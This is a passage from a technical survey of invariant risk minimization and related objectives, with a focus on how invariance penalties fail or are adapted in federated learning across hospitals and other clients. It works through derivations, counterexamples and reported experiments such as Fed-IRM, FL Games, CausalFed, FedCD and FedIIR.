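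Adding a third hospital where both shortcuts average *y* would expose their sum, which would average 2*y* there instead of 3*y*. Each new environment adds an equation that the surviving combinations of shortcuts must satisfy, until no combination satisfies them all. But a third hospital where both shortcuts average 1.5*y* would add nothing, because their sum would still average 3*y*.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a number of environments that suffices. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) restates their condition as more than $d - r + d/r$ environments that are not too nearly aligned, where $d$ is the dimension of the input and $r$ is the rank of the representation. With $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that means more than 100 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced this with a number that depends only on the shortcuts, and proved that fewer environments are not enough in their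 model. Images could still require many environments, because they could contain hundreds of shortcut dimensions.

There are several replies to this result:

- **Other algorithms.** Tang and colleagues cite a method, iterative feature matching, that needs a number of environments growing only with the logarithm of the number of shortcut dimensions. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, point out that its guarantee assumes unlimited data.
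- **More structure.** Kamath and colleagues proved that almost any two environments suffice for the original IRM constraint if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and their probabilities are analytic functions of some underlying parameters. An analytic function's behaviour over a small range determines it everywhere. With finitely many inputs there are also only finitely many ways to group them, so a model cannot fine-tune a combination of shortcuts until it passes. Mere continuity is not enough: in their counterexample, only colour's reliability varies over the first quarter of the parameter range and only shape's varies after that, so even infinitely many environments from the first quarter give no warning.
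- **Compression.** An information-bottleneck penalty removes shortcuts that add nothing to the stable features. In the hospital example, however, the sum of brightness and contrast adds a lot. If compression left room for only one feature, the loss would favour the sum over the stable feature.
- **Bayesian versions.** These keep a probability distribution over possible answers instead of committing to one. This can represent doubt about which features are stable, but it cannot supply the missing environment.

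*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states a positive result under a similar condition. IRM recovers the causal features if the environments span the possible interventions, but whether they do is in doubt.

### Invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM with nonlinear models can fail in a way that more training environments do not fix. They constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input's shortcut values fall inside a ball around a training environment's typical values, and behaves like ERM everywhere else.

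In high dimensions, almost every training example falls inside a ball. With 100 shortcut dimensions of variance 1 and balls whose squared radius is twice the average squared distance from the centre, at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside. The penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so this predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. But in a new environment whose shortcut averages are far enough from those in training, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough, the error rate can be around 97.5% or higher. The result extends to V-REx and similar objectives.

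The result proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. This may be true of hospitals, whose X-rays are easy to tell apart. In theory, training environments that cover the whole range of shortcut values would fix the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would then do just as well.

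### When the model fits its training data perfectly

A model that classifies every training example correctly can drive the IRMv1 penalty towards zero simply by becoming more confident. If its output is $+c$ or $-c$ and always has the right sign, the penalty in each environment is

$$\left(\frac{c}{1+e^{c}}\right)^2$$

The penalty is 0.0011 at $c = 5$ and about 0.0000002 at $c = 10$. Even with $\lambda$ at 100,000, the penalty at $c = 10$ adds only 0.02 to the objective. The formula does not depend on which features the model used, so a model that relies on a shortcut and memorises the exceptions gets the same penalty as one that relies on shape.

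Wald and colleagues proved that, in some simple settings, no method can reliably use the training data to find a stable classifier among those that fit the data perfectly, even though one exists. Their model has two environments, a stable signal, a shortcut whose strength differs between environments, and more input dimensions than training examples. In some settings of this model, any method that separates the training labels by more than a chosen margin, however small, has a worst-case error of at least 50%, with 99% probability.

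The proof uses the fact that when a linear model fits noisy examples in high dimensions, the useful part of its weight vector is a combination of the training examples. To classify all the examples from the larger environment with some margin, the model has to give them substantial total weight in that combination, which adds the shortcut they contain to the weight vector. The result requires the shortcut to be sufficiently strong relative to the stable signal, although the two can be of similar strength when one environment has much less data than the other.

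Wald and colleagues also proved that, on separable data, IRMv1 converges to the classifier with the largest margin as an added penalty on weight size shrinks to zero, so their negative result applies to IRMv1. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and V-REx improved on ERM in low dimensions. Their advantage faded once the dimension was high enough for perfect training accuracy, and IRMv1 eventually became nearly indistinguishable from ERM.

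Their repair trains one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine them, subject to an invariance constraint. Suppose the shortcut is half as strong in environment B as in environment A. Subtracting half of A's classifier from B's cancels the shortcut and keeps half of the stable signal. Since the second stage chooses only two numbers, it cannot memorise the data. The guarantee covers this linear model with a single shortcut direction, and it requires environments that differ noticeably and signals strong enough for the amount of data. On the waterbird images, a version of the procedure reduced the gap in missed waterbirds between backgrounds by about 20% on average, even with models large enough to make the ordinary penalty ineffective.

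Small clients are especially at risk from perfect fit. A hospital training a network with millions of parameters on 200 images can quickly fit them perfectly during local training, after which the hospital's penalty provides almost no information about shortcuts.

### How much data IRM needs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that if the environments differ only in their inputs, and $P(y|x)$ is the same in all of them, ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor. For large classes of models, the two methods also need about the same amount of data, so IRM has no clear advantage in this case.

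If the shortcut is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using the shortcut however much data it gets. IRM comes within a distance of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the stable predictor, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the penalty, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models, and $L'$ bounds how quickly the loss on one example can change as the output is rescaled. Halving the distance to the stable predictor requires 16 times as much data. The guarantee covers linear and polynomial relations and assumes sufficiently diverse environments. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the required number of environments grows like $n^p$, so quadratic relations among 10 inputs require on the order of 100 environments.

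This is consistent with the result on perfect fit. A class of models that can fit any labelling of $N$ examples contains at least $2^N$ models, so $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ grows at least in proportion to $N$. For any tolerance small enough to be useful, the required number of examples therefore always exceeds the number available.

The experiments of Ahuja and colleagues on variants of the coloured digits matched the theory. ERM and IRM performed similarly when only the inputs varied. When a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM's test error was 45%, well below ERM's 70% but only slightly better than guessing.

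### Penalty against loss

Sampling noise makes the penalty conflict with the loss. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. They then shifted these rates by up to half a percentage point, as finite samples would. After this shift, no useful predictor satisfied the constraint exactly any longer, and the constrained method predicted zero for every input.

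A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but the range of suitable values depends on how much data each environment has. With exact rates and squared loss, the shape-only predictor has a better objective value than ERM's predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. With the shifted rates, predicting zero beats shape alone once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300. Half a point is the typical sampling error in shape's agreement rate with 7,500 images per environment. With 75 images, the typical error is ten times as large, at 5 points, which would lower the upper limit to about 72. That leaves very little room to choose a penalty that removes colour without also removing shape.

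The objective can also have several local minima, even with squared loss. Kamath and colleagues found that standard optimisers sometimes stopped at the wrong one, so for the two-feature example they listed all the candidate solutions and compared them.

### Finding stable features can be computationally hard

The problem may be intractable even with exact data and enough environments. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear prediction in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero best predictor in both. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With only 30 variables, an exhaustive search would have to check more than a billion subsets.

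The problem stays hard even when the data identify a unique answer or when approximately correct predictions are enough. But this is a worst-case result about selecting from a list of variables, so it does not show that a particular hospital's problem is hard.

Gu and colleagues propose a way round it that borrows from sparse regression, where a penalty on the size of each weight pushes unneeded weights to zero. Their method minimises

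$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_j v_j\,|\beta_j|$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments and $v_j$ is large if including variable $j$ can make the best predictions differ between environments. A setting limits how much computation goes into $v_j$. With a small budget, the method provably recovers the stable predictor if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, which nobody needs to know in advance. Without that structure, the guarantee may require the full, exponential search.

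The method can also produce a model that is only partly invariant. In one version of the cow and camel problem, the background matches the animal in 95% of one environment's pictures and 70% of the other's. Ignoring the background is safest if this relation might reverse, but it lowers accuracy wherever the two still match more than half the time. Raising $\gamma$ gradually moves the model from the most accurate predictor on the training data to the stable one.

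### Counting environments in a federation

A client with data from only one environment gains nothing from running IRM alone because, as *Feature Matching Intervention* notes, the invariance condition then reduces to minimising the training loss. But clients can pool the variation across their environments. Tang and colleagues proved that their method can isolate all the shortcuts in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues if the federation has more environments than there are shortcut dimensions. Their proof assumes that every client has the same label prevalence and that labels are balanced within each environment.

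There can be far more clients than environments that help rule out shortcuts. Suppose 200 hospitals each have a different mixture of images from the two sources in the brightness and contrast example. The sum of brightness and contrast predicts the label the same way in both sources, and therefore in every mixture. It satisfies the invariance condition at all 200 hospitals, even though brightness and contrast each vary from one hospital to the next.

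According to *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, ZIN, which infers environments from extra information, explicitly assumes that all training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of linearly independent ones. Under that assumption, new clients that only mix the same sources in new proportions add data but cannot rule out any shortcut that is stable across those sources. Splitting the existing patients among more clients does not help either, and makes each client's estimates noisier. Adding one hospital where brightness and contrast both average *y* would expose the shortcut that data from the other 200 did not.

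## Invariance penalties when data cannot be shared

An invariance penalty compares environments, but in a federation no machine holds data from more than one client, so the clients and the server have to exchange enough information to make the comparison. The amount depends on the objective. This table lists the information a client needs about the others to compute its part of the gradient at the current shared model.

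| Objective | What a client must know about the others |
|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Nothing |
| V-REx | Their mean loss, which is one number |
| ICorr | Their mean covariance, which is one number |
| IGA | Their mean gradient, which has one number per parameter |
| IRM Games | Every other client's classifier |

### IRMv1 with one local step

IRMv1 looks like the easiest objective to federate because it is a sum with one term per environment, and each client can compute its own term without information about the others.

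Suppose each client takes one gradient step on its own term of the IRMv1 objective, using all its data, and the server averages the results with equal weights. The average equals one step of central training on the full objective, apart from a constant factor in the step size. FedAvg instead weights clients by their number of examples, which gives a version of IRMv1 that counts large environments more.

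Back de Luca, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation*, call this procedure Fed-IRM. Its messages are the same size as FedAvg's and contain no extra information. It also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages. However, it needs more rounds than FedAvg. Their models trained for 16,000 steps, which FedAvg can divide into 80 rounds of 200 local steps. At one step per round, the same training would take 16,000 rounds.

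### Why more local steps defeat the penalty

Letting each client take many steps on its own penalised loss reduces the number of communication rounds, but a client that trains long enough can remove the penalty while its model still uses the shortcut.

Let $\Phi_k$ be the model with the lowest possible loss on client *k*'s data. The client could have multiplied all the model's outputs by some number $s$, for example by changing the last layer. Since $\Phi_k$ is already the best model, a small change in $s$ cannot help, so

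$$\frac{d}{ds}\,R_k(s\cdot\Phi_k)\Big|_{s=1} = 0$$

IRMv1 squares this derivative to get its penalty, so the penalty at $\Phi_k$ is zero whatever features $\Phi_k$ uses. No model has a lower loss than $\Phi_k$, and the penalty is never negative, so no model has a lower penalised loss either. $\Phi_k$ is therefore the client's best model for every $\lambda$, including $\lambda = 0$, which is ordinary ERM.

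In the colour example, the client where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time learns a weight of 2.20 on colour, and the client with 80% agreement learns 1.39. Both learn a weight of 1.10 on shape. Each model has the right confidence for its own client, so neither incurs a penalty. Averaging the two on the server gives weights of 1.79 on colour and 1.10 on shape. The averaged model follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so on data where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, it classifies 10% of images correctly. With a large enough $\lambda$, central training on the same objective would favour shape alone.

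One local step avoids this because both clients then compute the penalty for the same model. Suppose that model uses only colour, with 85% confidence. More confidence would lower the first client's penalty, and less would lower the second's. Averaging mostly cancels these opposing changes and leaves a small reduction in the weight on colour. With many steps, each client adjusts the confidence to lower its own penalty before sending the server an update.

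Back de Luca and colleagues found that Fed-IRM's accuracy fell sharply when clients took more local steps per round. Their clients held handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, and the test digits were rotated by 75°. All clients also applied random rotations of up to 45° during training. Fed-IRM's accuracy on the test digits was 91.1% with one local step per round and 11% with 200. Central IRM reached 98.3%.

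The derivation explains only part of this. It implies that Fed-IRM with many local steps should behave like FedAvg, which scored 98.0% with 200 steps. Fed-IRM instead scored 11%, close to guessing among ten digits, so the penalty must have interfered with learning. Back de Luca and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty's sensitivity, and say that even in early rounds the local updates poorly matched the gradient of the full objective. A collapse towards constant outputs, which a large $\lambda$ can also cause in central training, would also fit this score. The one-step result may have fallen short of central IRM because of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using its recent gradients. Averaging steps that each client has rescaled separately is not the same as rescaling a step based on the average gradient.

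Bai and colleagues likewise note that IRM applied inside each client reduces to the ordinary federated algorithm when the client has only one environment. *Causality-inspired Federated Learning for Dynamic Spatio-Temporal Graphs* (2026) still uses the invariance principle, treating each client as an environment and requiring a single linear classifier, on top of a shared encoder, to be optimal for all of them. Whether such a requirement has any effect depends on where in training the clients compare their solutions.

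### V-REx as a reweighting of clients

V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across clients, so one client's term depends on how the others are doing. The dependence is slight. For $K$ clients with mean loss $\bar R$, the gradient of the variance is

$$\frac{2}{K}\sum_k (R_k-\bar R)(\nabla R_k-\nabla\bar R)$$

The deviations $R_k - \bar R$ add up to zero, so the term with $\nabla\bar R$ drops out. The gradient of the whole objective is then

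$$\sum_k \Big[1+\frac{2\lambda}{K}\,(R_k-\bar R)\Big]\nabla R_k$$

V-REx is therefore ordinary training with changing client weights. Clients count for more when their loss is above the mean and less when it is below. A client's weight turns negative when its loss is more than $K/(2\lambda)$ below the mean, and the step then tends to make the model worse for that client.

Negative weights let V-REx remove a shortcut that points the same way at every client. The colour-only predictor has a loss of 0.336 at the client with 90% agreement and 0.509 at the client with 80%. With $\lambda = 30$, their weights are −1.6 and 3.6, respectively. The resulting step has the same direction as a step on data where colour agrees with the label 72% of the time, which makes colour less reliable than shape, which agrees 75% of the time. Positive weights could not do this, because any positively weighted mixture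 of the two clients has at least 80% agreement.

As the model relies less on colour, the two losses get closer and the weights return towards 1. Training then favours colour again, as ordinary training does, so with a finite $\lambda$ the model still relies partly on colour.

A negative weight means that the federation is deliberately raising a hospital's loss. The hospital with the strongest shortcut has the lowest loss, so it gives up the most accuracy on its current patients and may reasonably question why it should take part.

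Back de Luca and colleagues built a federated version that moves the reweighting to the server. Each client reports its loss at the shared model, trains as usual and returns its update. The server combines the updates with the weights above, treating each update as a gradient. Each client sends only one extra number. The method also avoids the problem in Fed-IRM, because the server compares losses at a model that all the clients share. But subtracting the result of 200 local steps only roughly approximates a step that raises the client's loss.

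They also tested a federated version of MM-REx, a relative of V-REx from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. MM-REx assigns a fixed minimum weight to every client except the worst-performing one, which gets the remainder so that the weights sum to 1. With two clients and a minimum of −1, the weights are −1 and 2, which corresponds to 70% agreement in the colour example.

Neither version clearly improved on FedAvg. The table gives accuracy on the test environment without added augmentation. PACS and OfficeHome contain pictures in several styles, and each test used a style absent from training.

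| Method | Rotated digits | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 71.9% | 35.1% |
| Federated V-REx | 89.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| Federated MM-REx | 92.0% | 71.5% | 35.9% |

These results provide little evidence about shortcuts, because no shortcut was added to the data and a digit's rotation does not predict which digit it is. Random rotations helped more than either objective, raising FedAvg from 90.1% to 98.0%, but rotating a digit at 60° by up to 45° can bring it to 75° or beyond, so the training data then covered the test angle. Augmentation needs no communication, but using it against a shortcut requires knowing which feature to vary.

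Other researchers use the same penalty to make accuracy more equal across clients. In *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025), the clients apply it themselves. The server sends the shared model, the mean loss and the mean gradient, and each client returns its parameters, loss and gradient. The clients use the mean loss from the previous round to avoid a second exchange in each round. This overstates the objective by $\lambda/2$ times the squared change in mean loss, so the error shrinks as training converges. An exact version uses current values but needs more communication.

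Their messages are larger than necessary. When the mean loss is current, the mean gradient cancels in the average, as in the derivation above. A federation could run exact V-REx under secure aggregation with two exchanges per step. In the first, the clients would add up their losses. In the second, each client would multiply its gradient by its weight, and the server would add up the results. The server would learn the mean loss but no client's individual loss.

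Kharaghani and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, among 100 clients with very different mixes of classes. FedAvg reached 67.0% accuracy, the approximate loss-variance method 66.5% and the exact one 67.2%. The variance of accuracy across clients was 0.88, 0.81 and 0.88 respectively, so the penalty hardly changed either measure. The test covered only participating clients.

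### FL Games: each client as a player

FL Games, by Gupta and colleagues, adapts IRM Games to federated learning by making each client a player with its own classifier. In the simpler version, the classifiers work directly on the pixels. In the other, they take as input a representation $\Phi$ that the clients learn together.

Training with a learned representation alternates between two kinds of round:

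1. Every client takes one gradient step on its classifier, using a small batch of images. The server then sends each client copies of all the other clients' new classifiers.
2. Every client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to $\Phi$. The server averages these gradients, weighted by the number of examples, and updates $\Phi$.

All the clients can update at once, instead of taking turns as in IRM Games. When Gupta and colleagues increased the number of clients from 2 to 10 on coloured digits, the number of rounds needed rose sharply with turn-taking but not with parallel updates. Test accuracy with parallel updates was similar or better.

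Parallel moves do not stop the oscillations of IRM Games. Gupta and colleagues dampen these with a buffer that holds each client's recent classifiers, five in the runs they plot. When the buffer is full, a new classifier replaces the oldest. Client *k* then chooses $\bar w$ as if the model were

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[\bar w+\sum_{q\neq k} w^q+\sum_{q\neq k}\frac{1}{|B_q|}\sum_{j} w^q_j\Big]\circ\Phi$$

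where $m$ is the number of clients and $B_q$ is the buffer of client *q*'s past classifiers $w^q_j$. An extreme move by one client now has less influence on the others, because they also respond to its history. On coloured digits, the accuracy swung about every 50 rounds instead of at every step.

Once the classifiers stop changing, each opponent's past average equals its current classifier, so the formula counts every opponent twice while still dividing by $m$. An equilibrium of the buffered game therefore need not be an equilibrium of the original game, and the proof that equilibria are invariant no longer applies. With colour as the only feature, the original game has no equilibrium, but the buffered game has one, with a weight of 0.38 at the client with 90% agreement and 2.00 at the other. The averaged model then predicts from colour with 77% confidence. Training could settle at this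 equilibrium, but need not. Gupta and colleagues leave the theory of the buffered version to future work.

They also compute the gradient for $\Phi$ on all of a client's data instead of a small batch, which takes more computation on the client but makes each round more useful. Training on a set of altered photographs took an average of 102 rounds with parallel moves, the buffer and full gradients, compared with 558 for the turn-taking version without the buffer or full gradients.

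Here too, test accuracy on coloured digits fell as clients took more steps on their classifiers per round. When each client used all its data, training converged instead of oscillating, but to a lower test accuracy. This is awkward for the theory, which assumes that each client finds its exact best response.

### What FL Games achieved on digits and photographs

The coloured digits followed the original IRM experiment. Two training clients held 30,000 images each, and a third client, where colour usually did not match the label, was used for testing.

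For the other main test, Gupta and colleagues turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into a choice between vehicles and animals. They left out the frogs and flipped 25% of the labels, as with the digits. The shortcut was a black 5-by-5-pixel patch in the top left or top right corner, and its position agreed with the label at the same rates as colour had. The table shows results for the versions with parallel moves, taken from the first version of their paper.

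| Method | Digits, training | Digits, test | Photographs, training | Photographs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 12.5% | 85.4% | 13.1% |
| Pixels only | 58.0% | 67.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| Pixels only, buffer | 61.1% | 67.2% | 57.0% | 49.6% |
| Learned features | 52.9% | 68.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Learned features, buffer, full gradients | 63.1% | 65.7% | 45.8% | 49.9% |
| Ceiling without the shortcut | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

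On the digits, FedAvg clearly relied on colour, unlike FL Games. Without moving any images, FL Games reached a test accuracy of about 66–68%, close to that of central IRM.

A model that ignored colour would do about equally well on the training and test digits, but all four versions did worse on the training digits, by as much as 15 points. This suggests that they still used colour, treating each colour as evidence against the label it usually accompanied in training. Doing so lowers accuracy where colour usually agrees with the label and raises it where colour usually disagrees, as it did at this test client. At a client where colour was uninformative, the same models would probably score lower than 66–68%.

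The stopping rule may have encouraged this. Gupta and colleagues kept the rule from IRM Games, which ends training when training accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. When accuracy oscillates, the rule stops training when the ensemble is doing badly on the training data, which is when it relies least on colour or predicts against it. In a real federation, nobody would know that low training accuracy was a good sign, or how low to set the threshold.

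On the photographs, the turn-taking versions scored between 45.5% and 50.9%, and the whole range was about 46–52%. That is far above FedAvg's 13% but near chance for two classes. With four kinds of vehicle, five kinds of animal and 25% label noise, always answering "animal" would be right about 53% of the time. A later version of the paper reports 54.7% for the pixels-only method with a buffer, barely better than that. FL Games stopped the model from following the patch, but there is little sign that the model learned to tell vehicles from animals.

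The low accuracy may be partly due to the network, since the networks that Gupta and colleagues describe have only fully connected layers, which suit photographs poorly. The 75% in the table is a theoretical limit. Training the same network on photographs without patches would have shown how accurate it could be in practice.

FL Games also reveals more about clients' data than FedAvg does. In FedAvg, a client normally sees only the average of the others' models. In FL Games, it receives every other client's classifier, and anyone who obtains a classifier can probe it for information about the data it was fitted on. Each round of classifier updates requires 90 copies with 10 clients and 9,900 with 100. If the classifiers are linear, the server could instead send each client the sum of the others' classifiers, but this does not work for deeper networks, because averaging their outputs is different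 from averaging their parameters.

### Sending representations to the server

The server can compute an invariance penalty directly if clients send it processed versions of their examples. *Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy* (Francis, Tenison and Rish, 2021) proposed one such method, CausalFed. Each client runs its images through the network and sends the server the resulting representations and their labels. The server computes the IRM objective over all clients and sends back the gradient. Since the server evaluates every client's penalty before anyone updates the model, no client can first tune the model's confidence to its own data.

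CausalFed was tested on coloured digits with two clients holding 2,000 images each. FedAvg scored 80.3% in training but 11% on test data where colour agreed with the label in only 10% of images. CausalFed with the IRM penalty scored 59.3% in training and 60.3% on the test data. An alternative penalty, which pulls together the representations of randomly paired examples from different clients, scored 60.4% and 65.6%. With IRM, the training and test scores are nearly equal, as they should be for a model that ignores colour. This is better evidence of invariance than a high test score alone, although the test is small and artificial.

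The drawback is that information about individual patients leaves the hospital. The server receives the diagnosis and a numerical description of every image in the training data. The amount of communication also grows with the number of examples, whereas in FedAvg it depends on the size of the model.

Francis and colleagues nevertheless report a privacy benefit against membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. On coloured digits, the attack was right 79.2% of the time against FedAvg and 56.9% against CausalFed with IRM. This test measures leakage from the model but doesn't measure what the server can learn from the representations and labels it receives. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing representations raises privacy concerns.

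They therefore offer a variant, CausalFedGSD, in which the server sends every client a small shared dataset that covers several environments. The client applies the IRM penalty to these and its own data together, so no representation leaves the client. This also fixes the main fault of Fed-IRM, because a model that relies on the shortcut cannot have the right confidence in every environment if the shortcut's reliability differs between them. Test accuracy on coloured digits was 52.3% with the IRM penalty, 8 points lower than with CausalFed. The server also needs its own suitable labelled data, which the federation may lack for medical images.

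### FedCD: masks and risk-based weights

FedCD shares much less. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization*, give each client a mask, a set of multipliers that can weaken individual features before the final prediction. All the multipliers start at 1. The client trains the mask with its usual loss plus a penalty:

$$L_k + \lambda\,\|g_k-\bar g\|^2$$

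Here $g_k$ is the gradient of client *k*'s loss with respect to its mask, and $\bar g$ is the average of these gradients over all clients. If strengthening a feature would help one client and hurt another, their gradients differ and the penalty grows. Averaged over the clients, the penalty equals the variance of the gradients, so it is IGA's penalty applied to the mask alone. Guo and colleagues also penalise differences between clients' gradients.

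Each round adds one gradient in each direction, for the mask only, and no features or labels leave the client. But the gradients must be computed at a point where they are informative. At a client's own optimum, $g_k$ is zero, just like the scaling gradient in IRMv1. If every client sent its gradient after training to convergence, all the gradients would match and the penalty would vanish, even if every model used a different shortcut.

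FedCD also changes how the server weights the clients. Ma and colleagues cite V-REx as the inspiration and choose positive weights $v_k$ that add up to 1 and minimise the variance of $v_k R_k$. The variance is zero when all these products are equal, so the solution is

$$v_k = \frac{1/R_k}{\sum_j 1/R_j}$$

A client with a high loss therefore gets a low weight, which is the opposite of V-REx. In the colour example, the losses of the colour-only predictor give a weight of 0.60 to the client with 90% agreement and 0.40 to the other. Colour then agrees with the label in 86% of the weighted data, up from 85%, so the rule slightly strengthens the shortcut. The rule equalises the weighted losses by changing the weights, which leaves the model's reliance on colour untouched, whereas V-REx equalises them by changing the model.

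In practice the effect is small, because FedCD combines these weights with the clients' shares of the data, $p_k$, in the formula

$$c_k = \frac{\exp(\eta v_k+p_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\eta v_j+p_j)}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and clients of equal size, the final weights in the example are 0.53 and 0.47. The formula also reduces the effect of client size, so three hospitals with equal losses and 50%, 30% and 20% of the data would get weights of 39%, 32% and 29%.

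Ma and colleagues tested FedCD on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Three clients each held one style, and the fourth style was used for testing. Average accuracy across the four test styles was 82.3% for FedAvg, 84.8% with the masks, and 85.1% with both the masks and the new client weights. In object detection on three collections of driving images, each used in turn as the test, the average detection score rose from 39.5 to 43.7 with the masks and 44.9 with both. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, since Ma and colleagues report the best of several settings of $\lambda$ and $\eta$.

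It is less clear whether the masks remove shortcuts, because neither test contained a known one. During training the masks shrank features in general, with typical values falling from 0.05 to 0.03 in a painting and from 0.2 to 0.15 in a sketch. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger relative reduction in the painting to background and style, but they did not check which features the masks had weakened. Shrinking features can improve generalisation by itself, and FedL2R, which only penalises large features, scored 83.1% on PACS. The masks scored 1.7 points higher, which could be because they removed unstable features or only because they shrank features more flexibly. A test on coloured digits would have helped to separate these explanations, because the experimenter knows which feature the mask should remove from them.

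## Gradient agreement between clients

A client's gradient shows which changes to the shared model would lower that client's loss. Comparing gradients shows how one client's learning affects another. If client A takes a small step of size $\eta$ down its own gradient $g_A$, the loss of client B changes by about

$$-\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

where $g_B$ is B's gradient. The step helps B if the two gradients point in similar directions and hurts B if they point in opposing ones.

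An update that helps one client and hurts another probably encodes a relation that holds at only one of them. For example, if colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at one client and 10% at the other, raising the weight on colour lowers the loss at the first client and raises it at the second, while raising the weight on shape lowers it at both.

This test can miss shortcuts and flag harmless differences. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at one client and 80% at another, raising its weight from zero lowers the loss for both clients, so their gradients agree on a shortcut. Gradients can also disagree on something harmless, such as the intercept when prevalence differs between hospitals.

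### From predictions to gradients

FedIIR, the method of Guo and colleagues, starts from the invariance condition. For given features $\Phi$, let $w^*_c(z)$ be the best prediction at client $c$ when the features have the value $z$. The prediction disagreement is the largest difference between any two clients' best predictions:

$$I(\Phi, C) = \sup_{z}\ \sup_{c,\,c' \in C} \big|\,w^*_c(z) - w^*_{c'}(z)\,\big|$$

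Colour alone has a disagreement of 0.1 when it matches the label 90% of the time on one client and 80% on another, while shape alone has a disagreement of zero. Guo and colleagues prove that if the disagreement is zero, a single classifier is optimal for every client.

Computing the disagreement exactly would require training a separate classifier at every client each time $\Phi$ changed. FedIIR instead considers a single gradient step from the shared classifier, whose parameters are $\omega$. After that step, client $c$ has the parameters $\omega_c = \omega - \nabla_\omega R_c$, where $R_c$ is its average loss. A first-order Taylor approximation gives its new prediction:

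$$w(z;\omega_c) \approx w(z;\omega) - \nabla_\omega w(z;\omega)\cdot\nabla_\omega R_c$$

Subtracting the same expression for another client $c'$ removes the shared term $w(z;\omega)$. The difference between the two predictions is then, approximately, at most

$$\|\nabla_\omega w(z;\omega)\|\ \|\nabla_\omega R_c - \nabla_\omega R_{c'}\|$$

The second factor is the gap between the clients' classifier gradients, which they can compare without sharing any images. To avoid comparing every pair of clients, FedIIR compares each one with the average:

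$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_c\Big[R_c(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta) - \nabla_\omega \bar R(\theta)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the model's parameters, $\bar R$ is the mean loss over clients and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. IGA penalises the same kind of gap as FedIIR, but for all the parameters rather than only those of the classifier, which is usually the last few layers.

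In the colour example, the gradient with respect to the weight on colour is $p - a$, where $p$ is the model's confidence and $a$ is the rate at which colour agrees with the label. The two clients' gradients therefore differ by 0.1 at any level of confidence, the same as the prediction disagreement.

FedIIR trains both the features and the classifier, so the network can shrink the penalty without changing any prediction by scaling its features down and the classifier's weights up. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this in IRMv1 by fixing the classifier.

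In the scanner-mark example, the penalty favours the wrong feature, just as the invariance condition does. A classifier that uses only the mark, with 80% confidence, has no penalty because both hospitals' gradients are zero. FedIIR does penalise a classifier that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, because its intercept gradients are −0.225 at one hospital and 0.225 at the other.

### One round of FedIIR

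Each round has two exchanges with the server:

1. The server samples some clients and sends them the shared model. Each client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the classifier, using all its data. The server averages these gradients and sends back the result, $g_\omega$.
2. Each client trains on small batches, adding the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_\omega R_c - g_\omega\|^2$ to its loss. The server then averages the changes to the model, as in FedAvg.

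When few clients take part in a round, their average gradient may differ from that of the whole federation. Guo and colleagues therefore use a moving average that gives 95% of the weight to its previous value and 5% to the new gradients. The moving average matters most when several clients share an environment. If 50 clients are split almost evenly among three picture styles and the server samples three clients per round, all three will have the same style in about one round in ten.

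Small batches inflate this penalty, as they do IRMv1's. In the colour example, each client's gradient for colour differs from the average by 0.05, so the squared gap is 0.0025. The gap for shape is zero. With batches of 32 images, sampling noise adds an average of 0.0039 for colour and 0.0059 for shape, which is the noisier predictor. The totals are then 0.0064 for colour and 0.0059 for shape, so the penalty hardly distinguishes the shortcut from the stable feature. Larger batches would separate them better.

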